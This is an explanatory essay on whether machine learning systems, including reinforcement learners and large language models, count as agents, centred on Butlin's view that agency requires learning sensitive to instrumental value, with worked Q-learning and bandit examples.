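# Does agency in AI systems require learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, and do large language models have it?

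## What does it mean to call a machine learning system an agent?

An agent is something that can act, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. People are agents and so, on most accounts, are many other animals. A landslide is not an agent, even though it can have large effects. Whether any computer program is an agent is disputed. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) proposed that, roughly, a system is an agent only if it produces its outputs because it learned, from feedback, that such outputs help to bring about later results. This proposal is hard to judge partly because engineers and philosophers use the word "agent" for different things.

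Engineers use the word "agent" very broadly. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig apply it to anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, then sucks up the dirt if there is any and moves to the other square if there isn't. Even a pocket calculator qualifies, since it can be described as choosing to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", though Russell and Norvig add that this description would hardly help anyone understand a calculator. They intend the concept as a tool for analyzing systems and don't claim that it divides the world into agents and non-agents.

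Some engineering definitions require more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reserves "agent" for systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt how they act. Reinforcement learning researchers, who train systems by reward, call whatever they are training an "agent", even while it still picks its moves at random. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that this habit assumes the system is an agent from the start, and recommends the neutral word "policy". Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, would keep "agent" but narrow it towards what philosophers mean, so that it applies only when something can be "up to" the system.

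Philosophers begin by distinguishing doing something from merely having effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry notes that, in the loosest sense, anything that causes a change is an agent. The encyclopedia's *Action* entry separates cases more finely. Ants building a nest act in a sense in which a fire burning a log does not, and a long tradition holds that a person knitting a sweater does something of a further kind, because reason guides it. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. If a sleeper's arm goes up because somebody tickles her, she has not done anything, even though her arm has moved.

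*Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) distinguishes two questions in this puzzle. The first is whether a system did something or it merely happened to the system, and the second is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have spent nearly all their effort on the first, because they took healthy adult humans as their examples and hardly anyone doubted that those can act. With an AI system, the second question is open. The system might produce its outputs only in the sense that a volcano destroys villages or a scarecrow frightens off birds, without acting. Wong complains that Russell and Norvig simply assume that AI systems can act. The calculator passage weakens that charge, because it treats the notion of an agent as a tool for analysis, not as a claim about what really acts. For the same reason, citing the engineering definition can't settle the philosophical question.

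The two uses still differ. On 22 May 2026 IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, held a symposium on the subject, which Facal (2026) reported in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, treated agency as a matter of degree and offered technical signs of it, such as long-term planning and direct impact on the world. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher, held that language models are not agents in any meaningful sense because they lack beliefs, desires and intentions. Xabier Barandiaran, who ties agency to the way organisms maintain themselves, described current AI as intelligence without agency. The disagreement was only partly between disciplines. Jeff Sebo, also a philosopher, thought it a mistake to ask whether AI systems are "really" agents, and proposed distinguishing levels of agency. In his scheme, minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour,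 interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy; intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions; and rational agency adds the capacity to reflect on these and revise them.

Butlin's proposal concerns minimal agency, the least demanding kind, which separates agents from things that are not agents at all. Humans make plans, collaborate, feel emotions and reflect on their own motives, but Butlin thinks none of this is essential to being an agent. Starting with minimal agency also has a practical advantage. *Agency* (Pacherie, 2026) notes that philosophers who take human intentional action as their model then find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. Moral responsibility would be an even worse starting point, since a cat stalking a bird is clearly doing something even though nobody blames it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that language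 models lack the kind of agency that responsibility requires, partly because picking outputs at random from a learned distribution does not amount to choice. Even if that is right, it would not settle whether a language model is an agent in the minimal sense.

An agent must be subject to some standard of success, but that is not enough to make something an agent. Butlin considers a glacier and a heart. Nothing counts as success or failure for a glacier, so it is not an agent. A heart can pump well or badly by the standard of its biological function, but it is not an agent either.

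### How machine learning systems learn

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers in response to feedback, and the main training methods differ in what the feedback contains.

In supervised learning, the feedback is the correct output, or label, for each input. The system estimates the label, a loss function measures how far the estimate is from the true label, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the system's weights to reduce the loss. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned in this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each picture, it outputs a probability for every category. A common loss for such tasks is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. If AlexNet gives "panda" a probability of 0.2 for a picture of a panda, the loss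 is about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.51. AlexNet's output does not affect which picture it receives next.

Next-token prediction works in much the same way, except that nobody has to write the labels. A token is a word or part of a word. The system receives a stretch of existing text and outputs a probability for every token that might follow, and the training program compares these with the token that does follow. Van Duijn and colleagues list this as a separate method, autoregressive learning, because it needs no labelled examples, while Butlin groups it with supervised learning. Butlin's grouping seems better for the question of agency because, as in other supervised learning, the feedback includes the correct output and a wrong guess doesn't change the rest of the text.

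In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards rather than correct answers. The environment is in some state s, and the system responds with an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. The system's policy, written π(s), is the rule it uses to select an action in each state. An episode is one run of interaction. Training changes the policy so that the system collects more total reward.

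DQN, a program that Mnih and colleagues described in 2015, learned to play Atari video games by this method and reached human-level scores. Its states are screen images, its actions are the moves a human player could make with a joystick, and its reward comes from the game score. DQN receives only the change in the score and the next screen, never the right move, and a jump in the score may be due entirely to a move made much earlier. Working out which actions deserve the credit is known as the credit assignment problem.

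An output's instrumental value is the value it has because of what it makes possible later, rather than what it earns immediately. For example, buying a train ticket is worthwhile because it lets you make the journey. In a game, a player might have time either to take a coin worth 10 points or to climb a ladder that earns nothing itself but leads to a room with 100 points. A player who counts only the next reward will take the coin, while one who counts rewards over the whole episode will climb the ladder.

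### From pretrained model to chatbot

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is a product with one factor for each token:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

A model that can predict each token from the ones before it can be used to produce text. Software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

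Companies turn such a model into a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large stock of existing text. The pretrained model will continue whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question. Fine-tuning is further training of the same weights. It may be supervised, with example answers for the model to match, or it may use reinforcement learning. For instance, OpenAI made InstructGPT from the pretrained model GPT-3 by using reinforcement learning to improve its responses, as judged by people.

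Software added around a model can change what the whole system does without changing the model's weights. Van Duijn and colleagues use the word "harness" for code that assembles the model's input, runs external tools, tracks progress on a task and calls the model again until the task is done. They allow that a harness may also feed results back into further reinforcement learning. A language model with a harness is called a language agent, whether or not it is an agent. Appearances are a poor guide to whether it is one. A pretrained model with an elaborate harness may look busier and more purposeful than a model that has had extensive reinforcement learning but has no harness.

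### Cases for testing a criterion

| System | Input | Output | Feedback that shaped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Heating on or off | None: its designers fixed the response |
| Image classifier (AlexNet) | A picture | Probabilities for 1,000 categories | The correct label |
| Game-playing program (DQN) | The screen | A joystick move | Changes in the score |
| Chatbot | The conversation so far | The next token | The next token in existing text, then often example answers or rewards |

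Russell and Norvig's definition counts all of these systems as agents. Butlin finds it unappealing to call a thermostat an agent, even though its internal state tracks the temperature and its output corrects the temperature. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, take a similar view of motion-sensitive light switches, which they think have little agency. They also report that people do not typically consider image classifiers agents, because these systems take no actions beyond predicting and categorising. This seems right as a report of how people classify these systems, but the explanation is nearly circular because it assumes that issuing a label is not an action, which is the point in dispute. Chai and Railton do describe AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, as an artificial agent, and Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial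 agency*, argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency.

A good criterion has to classify these clear cases correctly and explain the classification. A list of agents would classify them correctly, but it would explain nothing and couldn't be applied to new systems. Simple rules tend to misclassify some of the cases. For example, counting anything that responds to its environment as an agent wrongly includes the thermostat. Requiring that the system learned its behavior excludes the thermostat but still wrongly includes AlexNet.

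There may be no clear cases of agency. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every verdict on agency depends on prior choices about where the system's boundary lies, which variables count as causes, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, and a rock fits the goal of rolling down a hill. These examples show that a criterion for agency needs some principle for excluding such goals, but not that all such principles are equally good. Abel and colleagues leave open which ones are defensible. A criterion that could explain why the rock's "goal" is idle would give us a reason to prefer its principle to the alternatives.

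Chai and Railton prefer to place systems along seven dimensions, including representation, planning, learning and autonomy, rather than divide them into agents and non-agents. They think a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner each have some claim to being an agent. But they also hold that the larva, which swims towards light and avoids threats, is fundamentally different from a grain of sand in the same current. So even those who treat agency as a matter of degree have to specify the minimum for counting as an agent.

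The chatbot is an unclear case, since informed people at the same symposium disagreed about whether systems of this kind are agents. Including or excluding it therefore doesn't by itself count in favor of a criterion. A criterion has to be tested on the thermostat, the classifier and the game-playing program.

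## Why would agency depend on how a system learned?

It is surprising that agency would depend on how a system learned. When we ask why someone opened a window, we expect to hear that they wanted fresh air, not how they learned to open windows. Butlin took the idea from the American philosopher Fred Dretske (1932–2013), who held that action is behaviour governed by thought. Dretske set out his theory mainly in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, and he appealed to the past to solve a puzzle about what thoughts do.

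Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, introduces the puzzle with the example of raising your arm to switch on a computer. Nerve signals and muscle contractions seem to explain the movement completely, so it is hard to see what your reasons could add. Dretske compared this to a vending machine, which releases a drink because of a coin's size and shape, not its monetary value. Perhaps beliefs likewise move the body through their physical properties, and what they are about makes no difference. Thought would then never govern behaviour in Dretske's sense, which requires thoughts to cause behaviour because of their content.

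His answer distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A thermostat switches on the heating when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat switches on the heating rather than the washing machine. The structuring cause, which does explain this, is the work of whoever wired it up. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* gives a similar example, in which moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Dretske could therefore concede that biological events trigger an animal's movements. What an internal state indicates about the world would still matter if it explained how the animal came to have its wiring.

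### Dretske's three conditions

Butlin condenses the theory into three conditions. For outputs of some type B to be actions:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in R-states.
3. This learning happens partly because R-states correlate with E.

A particular output is then an action if an R-state causes it through the connection that learning built. A system is an agent if it performs actions.

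Take a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, which meets the first condition. At first, this state has no special connection with pecking. The bird pecks at various things as it explores, and some of them are red pellets, which taste good. The reward strengthens the connection between the visual state and pecking until the bird picks out red pellets and eats them, which meets the second condition. The third condition is met because the correlation between the visual state and red pellets helps explain why the connection formed. If the same state had occurred just as often in front of gravel, pecking in that state would not have been reliably rewarded, and the connection would not have formed.

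Dretske says that the visual state now represents red pellets, or even that the bird "believes" there are red pellets in front of it. This belief can be false because learning gives the visual state the function of indicating red pellets, and it can fail at that function, as when a red bead fools the bird. As Ludwig explains, a mere sign, in Dretske's sense, can't be false, because it occurs only when the thing it indicates is there. For Dretske, the bird's desire for food is simply its tendency to form connections like this one when a movement brings food.

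Ludwig thinks the theory fails as an account of reasons because a belief can lead to almost any behaviour, depending on what else the person believes and wants. Someone who thinks you have insulted them may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, and a connection between one internal state and one movement can't explain all of these responses. Ludwig also objects that the visual state gets the function of indicating red pellets only when it comes to cause pecking, so that function can't explain why it came to cause pecking.

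These are serious objections to Dretske's larger aim of showing how the content of a belief explains what a person does. They are weaker against the three conditions as a test for minimal agency, because the third condition refers only to the correlation, which existed before the learning began. Also, a bird could be an agent with far fewer possible responses than an insulted person has.

### Could evolution or design do the same work?

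A thermostat meets the first condition because its internal state tracks the temperature. Dretske's other example is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. It must have an internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change. Neither system learned its response, so neither meets the second condition. If Dretske dropped the learning requirement, he would have to say that thought governs the thermostat's switching and the plant's change of colour.

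Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, challenged this requirement. As Butlin presents it, the challenge is to explain why only learning should produce agents, when evolution or an engineer can also match an internal state with a feature of the world and a suitable behaviour.

One could reply that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. Butlin rightly calls this reply simple but unsatisfying, since it gives no reason why they aren't agents. The verdict on plants is also disputed. Segundo Ortin and Calvo argue, from evidence on plant decision-making, anticipation, learning and memory, that plants can literally be called cognitive agents. Some of that evidence concerns learning, so a defender of Dretske could accept the claim for plants that learn and still exclude the gilia's change of colour. But their argument does suggest that we shouldn't rely much on how odd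 it sounds to call a plant an agent.

A theory can also exclude the thermostat without mentioning learning. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that we may explain an animal's behaviour by what it wants and thinks when this reveals a pattern that a chemical explanation would miss. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those cases. In a thermostat, one mechanism covers everything it does. An animal born with a varied enough set of responses could pass this test without having learned any of them.

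So a defender of Dretske needs a positive reason for requiring learning, and Dretske had one for designed systems. In an essay excerpted in *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he argues that a recipe for making thought can't include anyone's thoughts among the ingredients, because that would be like making candy out of candy. The thermostat's wiring does depend on the correlation between its internal state and the temperature, but only because an installer knew about the correlation and used it, so the installer's thinking explains the wiring.

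That reply doesn't apply to the gilia, because nobody designed it. The best reply here seems to be that natural selection acts on populations, as Butlin notes, while learning acts on individual systems. The bird pecks at red pellets because its own pecking brought it food. The gilia changes colour because of what happened to its ancestors, and the results of its own colour change won't affect what it does next year.

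Räz (2016) turns this thought into an argument in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*. Agency requires control, which means that the mechanism producing the behaviour must belong to the agent, and Räz thinks a mechanism comes to belong to an agent only through learning. In an artificial system, we can watch the designers give up control as the system acquires it. Räz credits this idea of a gradual handover to Dennett's later work, so Dennett may be less opposed to the learning requirement than the 1991 challenge suggests. Butlin mentions a related idea from Russell and Norvig, that an agent should be autonomous, meaning partly independent of the knowledge its designers gave it.

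The argument from control implies that newborn humans are not agents, an uncomfortable consequence that Räz accepts. Inherited behaviour in animals is harder to dismiss. If an ant builds nests entirely by instinct, it still seems to be doing something, and it is not obvious why the nest-building isn't the ant's own just because the ant never learned it. Butlin says that there is more to be said about this, but grants Dretske the point in order to move on. The learning requirement is therefore partly an assumption in Butlin's proposal, and it is better justified in excluding thermostats than in excluding ants.

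### AlexNet meets the conditions

Butlin's own complaint is that Dretske asks for too little. AlexNet, the image classifier, seems to meet all three conditions.

AlexNet does learn, in a reasonable sense of the word, since feedback improves its performance and its designers built it to change in this way. After some training, a pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, which meets Dretske's first condition. AlexNet has also learned to give a high probability to "panda" when this pattern occurs, which meets the second. It meets the third because it learned to do this as a result of the pattern's correlation with pictures of pandas. Training tends to preserve the weights that lead from the pattern to the "panda" output, since they usually give the correct label. If the pattern had occurred with pictures of buses instead, those weights would usually have given the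 wrong label. So on Dretske's theory, AlexNet performs the action of labelling pandas. But Butlin says that AlexNet pursues no goal and that it isn't natural to call it an agent.

People labelled AlexNet's training pictures, so a defender of Dretske might argue that human thoughts are among the ingredients again and that AlexNet fails the test after all. But we can remove the human labels from the example. Imagine a network that learns to predict tomorrow's temperature from today's weather readings, with a thermometer supplying the correct answer each day. No person's judgement enters into the labels, and the network seems no more like an agent than AlexNet does.

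Dretske's account of desire suggests a more promising answer. The bird's pecking brings it food, but AlexNet's output brings it nothing, since the training program supplies the same label whatever the output. So perhaps AlexNet can't act because it has something like beliefs but no desires. However, the loss does depend on the output, and if the bird can want food, it's unclear why AlexNet can't want a low loss. There may be a good reason, but it would have to explain when learning is directed at a result, which the three conditions don't do.

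The defender could accept without contradiction that AlexNet acts, since a state that represents pandas by Dretske's standards does control the label. The defender could say that AlexNet is a very limited kind of agent and that we are reluctant to call it one because we are thinking of richer cases. But spam filters and translation tools would then be agents for the same reason, which Dretske would probably not have accepted. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this strange, since *Explaining Behavior* had already discussed learning in artificial neural networks.

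So AlexNet alone doesn't refute Dretske. Saying that it is unnatural to call AlexNet an agent is no better than saying the same about a thermostat, which Butlin found unsatisfying as a reply to Dennett. The counterexample therefore depends on the claim that AlexNet has no goal. AlexNet can certainly get things right or wrong, so Butlin has to explain how a system can be subject to that standard without having a goal.

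### Functions come from history, but goals need more

Biology has a well-developed account of standards that don't involve goals. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. According to the selected-effects theory, which Butlin describes as a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, this is because hearts exist today as a result of selection for pumping. The theory also explains how a heart can malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump is still supposed to, because its function depends on why hearts exist, not on what this one can do. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers have used the same idea to explain how thoughts can be about things. On such theories, what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

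A thing can exist because of one of its effects without that effect being its function. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that, roughly, any such effect is a function, and Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample three years later. A gas hose springs a leak, and the leak persists because the escaping gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function.

In 2018, Nicholas Shea responded by identifying particular processes that give rise to functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, instead of looking for a single general formula. He included learning because, like selection, it builds complex systems that can reliably bring about results in varied circumstances. No such process produced the leak, which merely persisted. Butlin adds that real learning processes are products of natural selection or design, and so have functions themselves.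 That makes it less arbitrary to say that what they produce has functions too.

Butlin sets out the analogy between the two processes roughly as follows.

| | Natural selection | Learning from feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | A population | One system |
| What the process keeps or alters | Traits of organisms | Behavioural dispositions or network weights |
| Input | The environment a new generation faces | What the system receives |
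| Output | The effects of the organisms' traits | What the system produces |
| Feedback | How many offspring the organisms have | Labels, rewards or other results |

AlexNet fits the right-hand column. Training kept certain weights because they led to the correct label for pictures of pandas, so producing that label is their function. When AlexNet labels a panda as a bus, it makes a real error, and the standard it fails to meet doesn't depend on an observer. Its history therefore gives it both a function and a standard for error, as the heart's history does.

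But that is not enough to give a system a goal. A heart beats faster when its owner runs, which helps the owner keep running, but the heart has no goal. AlexNet is a whole system and the heart is only an organ, but this difference doesn't give AlexNet a goal, since whole systems can have functions too, and AlexNet's is to classify images. For Butlin, a goal is a standard for judging what a system does by what it leads to. In the game with the coin and the ladder, climbing is a good move only because of the room at the top, whereas "panda" is the right label for a picture of a panda whatever picture comes next. Saying that AlexNet's goal is to label pictures correctly only renames its function, and explains nothing about its outputs that the function didn't already explain.

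## When does a system learn to act for the sake of later results?

Butlin thinks that two differences between DQN and AlexNet matter for agency. DQN's feedback never includes the correct output, and its outputs affect the inputs that follow. It can do well only by learning which moves lead to screens where points are available. Butlin turns this contrast into a criterion, the instrumental view. An entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

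1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, and it does so as a result of a process that includes learning.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about input-output-input contingencies influences the process, and the process functions to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction.

The phrase "some of its outputs" allows for an agent to have outputs that aren't actions, such as a person's sneezes. "Selectively" means that the output varies with the input. The process only has to "include" learning because reasoning may also be part of it.

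An input-output-input contingency is the fact that, after one input, a certain output tends to bring about a certain further input. In the game with the coin and the ladder, one such fact is that moving up from the foot of the ladder leads to the room at the top. Reinforcement learning researchers write these facts as a transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Information about the contingencies has to influence the system's learning, but it can do so indirectly, and the system need not store the transition function.

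In reinforcement learning, the "specific form of feedback" is reward. The learning process "functions to promote" reward in the same sense that the heart functions to pump blood. Engineers built the learning rule, or evolution shaped it, because such rules tend to raise reward, so it isn't enough that reward happens to go up. "Over episodes" means that the process promotes the total reward for a whole run, rather than each reward separately. Reinforcement learning also works on tasks with no natural end, so an episode can be any stretch of interaction over which rewards add up.

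Butlin warns against reading the conditions separately, because the learning itself has to be sensitive to instrumental value. A robot programmed to get through one particular maze makes each turn because of where it leads, though the robot has learned nothing. If it also learns to recognise its owner's face, it learns some things and does other things for the sake of later results, but it still hasn't learned to do anything because of later results. Putting a system where its outputs have consequences isn't enough either. If someone rigged AlexNet's training so that answering "panda" brought easier pictures, AlexNet would not learn to exploit this, because its weights would still change based only on the correct label for the current picture.

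### How credit passes backwards

DQN uses a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action, it calculates the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received. Q(s′, a′) is the reward the system currently expects from the new state onward if it takes the action it rates highest there. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. R + γQ(s′, a′) is a revised estimate of what the action was worth. The error is the revised estimate minus the old one. The system then moves the old estimate towards the revised one by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate.

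In a small environment much like one of Butlin's, a system in state s1 can choose action a2 or a3. Action a2 earns nothing and leads to state s2, where action a4 earns 10 and ends the episode. Action a3 earns 1 and ends the episode immediately. γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and every estimate starts at 0. The system takes each route twice and updates its estimate after every step.

| Step | Temporal-difference error | New estimate |
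| --- | --- | --- |
| First pass, a2 in s1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | Q(s1, a2) = 0 |
| First pass, a4 in s2 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | Q(s2, a4) = 5 |
| First pass, a3 in s1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Q(s1, a3) = 0.5 |
| Second pass, a2 in s1 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | Q(s1, a2) = 2.25 |
| Second pass, a4 in s2 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | Q(s2, a4) = 7.5 |
| Second pass, a3 in s1 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Q(s1, a3) = 0.75 |

After one pass along each route, the system would choose a3, because its estimate is 0.5 and a2's is 0. After two passes, it would choose a2, whose estimate is now 2.25 compared with 0.75 for a3, even though a2 earned nothing either time. The estimate for a2 rose because a2 leads to s2, where the estimate for a4 had already risen. If a2 had led to an empty state, its estimate would have stayed at 0. So the system's choice depends on which input follows which output. With many more passes, the estimate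 for a2 approaches 9 and the estimate for a3 approaches 1.

The discount factor makes this possible. If γ is 0, the estimate for a2 never moves, and the system settles on the single point from a3. The program and environment are the same, but the system no longer meets the condition about instrumental value. If γ is 0.05, the estimate for a2 approaches 0.5, still below 1, so the system again settles on a3. The later reward did influence the estimate, but it counted for too little to change the choice. A system can therefore be sensitive to instrumental value and still be short-sighted. Anyone who thinks that agency comes in degrees may find it suspicious that such a small change to one number separates an agent from a non-agent.

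### Which methods qualify

Butlin applies the view to several other methods that reinforcement learning researchers study.

| Method | What the system gets from experience | How later rewards affect its choices | Agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | An estimated value for each action in each state | Credit passes back from later actions to earlier ones | Yes |
| Monte Carlo control | The average total reward that followed each action | The totals include later rewards | Yes |
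| R-Max | A model of the environment and its rewards | The system searches ahead through the model | Yes |
| Planning with a supplied model | Nothing | The system searches ahead through the model | No |
| Typical bandit learning | The average reward from each choice | They don't, since choices don't affect what comes next | No |

Monte Carlo control works only in environments where episodes end. The system follows a fixed policy through many episodes and records, for each action it took in each state, how much reward it collected afterwards. It averages these totals, changes its policy to favour the actions with higher averages, and starts again. In the small environment, it would find that episodes beginning with a2 earned 10 and episodes beginning with a3 earned 1. It would never use the fact that a2 leads to s2, but that fact still affects the learning because it helps to determine the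 totals, and Butlin counts this as enough.

R-Max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, handles the same fact much more explicitly. It keeps one table of the state it expects after each action and another of the reward it expects in each state. It uses these to compare every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total reward. It would take a3 if it looked only one step ahead, but it takes a2 when it looks two steps ahead. Q-learning carries information about reward backwards through a sequence of actions, while R-Max uses its model to look forwards. On Butlin's view, this difference doesn't matter for minimal agency, since both systems choose a2 because of what they learned about later reward.

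The exclusion of planners is harder to accept. A planner receives a complete model of the environment from its programmer and calculates the best policy. Given the facts about s1 and s2, it would choose a2 before taking a step. It plainly chooses a2 because of what a2 makes possible, and more explicitly than a Monte Carlo system does. Butlin excludes planners because they don't learn, and adds that they have little autonomy. But the programmer supplied only the model, and in a large environment might have no idea which action the planner will choose.

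A very small difference can also decide whether a system qualifies as an agent. If the programmer leaves out one number, the reward for a4, and the planner has to visit s2 to find it, its later choice of a2 results from a process that includes learning, so it seems to qualify. AlphaZero is a real example of this mixture, since its programmers gave it the rules of chess but it had to learn which positions were promising. Butlin could correctly reply that what the system learned for itself is what explains its choice, but this supports excluding pure planners only if agency requires learning in the first place. Butlin took that requirement from Dretske's theory without fully defending it.

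*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. On the most natural reading, a planner has this ability, since it works out what would happen if it took each action, and DQN lacks it, since DQN never predicts the next screen. On a looser reading, DQN might have it too, because a Q-value estimates how much reward would follow from an action the system doesn't take. Butlin objects that accounts that rely on reasoning in the moment have trouble separating DQN from AlexNet, as neither does much reasoning before it responds. This objection is fair only if DQN is a clear case of an agent, as Butlin believes. Someone who accepted the natural reading could reply that neither DQN nor AlexNet is an agent.

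### Is a gambler at a slot machine acting for later results?

In a bandit problem, a system chooses among several options, like slot machines that each pay out at random from their own range of rewards, and must learn which one pays best. Its choices don't change the machines, so it never needs to exploit the effects of its outputs on later inputs. Butlin concludes that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents.

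Yet a pull can have instrumental value because of the information it gives. Suppose arm A always pays 5, while arm B pays either 0 every time or 8 every time, with equal probability. The expected payout of B is 4, so a gambler with one pull should take A. A gambler with ten pulls should try B first. If it pays 8, the gambler stays with B and earns 80 in total. If it pays 0, the gambler switches to A for the other nine pulls and earns 45. The average is 62.5, compared with 50 for taking A every time. The first pull of B has a lower expected payout than a pull of A, but it is worth making because it shows the gambler which arm to choose afterwards.

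Most programs for bandit problems don't reason this way. A common one usually pulls the arm with the best average so far, but on a small fraction of turns it pulls an arm at random. It learns which arm has the best payouts, but not that exploring is useful, because the programmer decided that in advance. Its exploration is like the turns of the preprogrammed maze robot, so Butlin's verdict seems right for programs of this kind. Other programs treat what they have learned so far as the state and plan how each pull would change it. An exact calculation is infeasible for long runs, because with two arms, two possible payouts and 1,000 turns, the tree of possibilities has 2²⁰⁰⁰ branches. But a program that approximated it would choose pulls partly for their effects on its own later information. If its input includes a record of past payouts, its pulls do affect its inputs, and it should qualify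 for the same reason as R-Max. Butlin's verdict allows for such exceptions, since it is qualified with "generally".

The bird that learns to eat red pellets raises a worse problem with ordinary bandit learners. Butlin uses this example to introduce Dretske's theory of agency, but nothing in it requires one peck to affect which pellet the bird meets next. It has the form of a bandit problem with a clue, as if slot machines changed colour to show which arm would pay. As told, then, the example doesn't give the bird any learning that the instrumental view would count towards agency.

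A hypothetical animal that learns only from immediate rewards could learn to eat red pellets and leave blue ones alone, but it would never learn to do anything whose reward comes later. Denying that this animal is an agent seems at least as odd as calling a thermostat an agent. Real birds can surely learn in more complex ways, and Butlin notes that scientists widely use reinforcement learning to explain how animals learn values and select actions.

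We could instead draw the line between systems that learn from rewards for the outputs they try and systems that learn from correct answers. This would count the animal and the bandit learner as agents while still excluding AlexNet. But it would also count a program that learns which headline to show each visitor from how often people click, and such a program seems hardly more like an agent than a spam filter. Butlin's idea that agency involves judging outputs by what they lead to implies that bandit learners are not agents. Our judgements about these cases give that conclusion little independent support, because they are weak or conflicting.

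### Evolution on whole-episode scores

Engineers can also train a system by trying many versions of it and keeping the best ones. *Evolutionary Algorithms*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, describes this as a way to solve reinforcement learning problems by searching through whole policies. The search can be very slow because there are mⁿ policies for m actions and n states, so even a game with four actions and six states has 4,096. It also wastes experience because the algorithm evaluates each policy only as a whole, after the episode ends, and doesn't learn from a single mistake, such as going left in a particular state, when it happens.

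Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nonetheless made a version of the idea work on language models with billions of weights. In each round, their program makes small random changes to the model's weights, producing 30 or so variants. Each variant answers problems and receives a score for each complete answer. The program then updates the weights by this rule:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

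Here θ stands for the weights, α for the learning rate, N for the number of variants and εₙ for the random change in variant n. Zₙ measures how far that variant's score was above or below the average. The weights therefore move towards changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below it.

In one of their tests, the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. To make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can write 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The method raised the accuracy of one Llama model with eight billion weights from 8.1% to 61.2%, while the best reinforcement learning method they tried reached 51.3%. It beat the reinforcement learning methods on all seven models compared. These results matter for the instrumental view because the opening of an answer in this task is useful mainly for the rest of the answer it makes possible.

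Butlin doesn't discuss this kind of training, and the 2022 paper suggests different answers about whether it qualifies. The condition about instrumental value requires only that information about contingencies influence the process. Whole-answer scores carry such information, just as the totals in Monte Carlo control do. If an opening stopped leading to correct answers, variants that used it would score lower and the weights would move away from it. But when Butlin explains how systems get goals, he describes reinforcement learning systems as storing information about how inputs relate to the feedback that follows, and using it to modify themselves. A Monte Carlo system stores a total for each action in each state. The program that Qiu and colleagues used keeps only a score for each variant and a number from which it can recreate the variant's random change.

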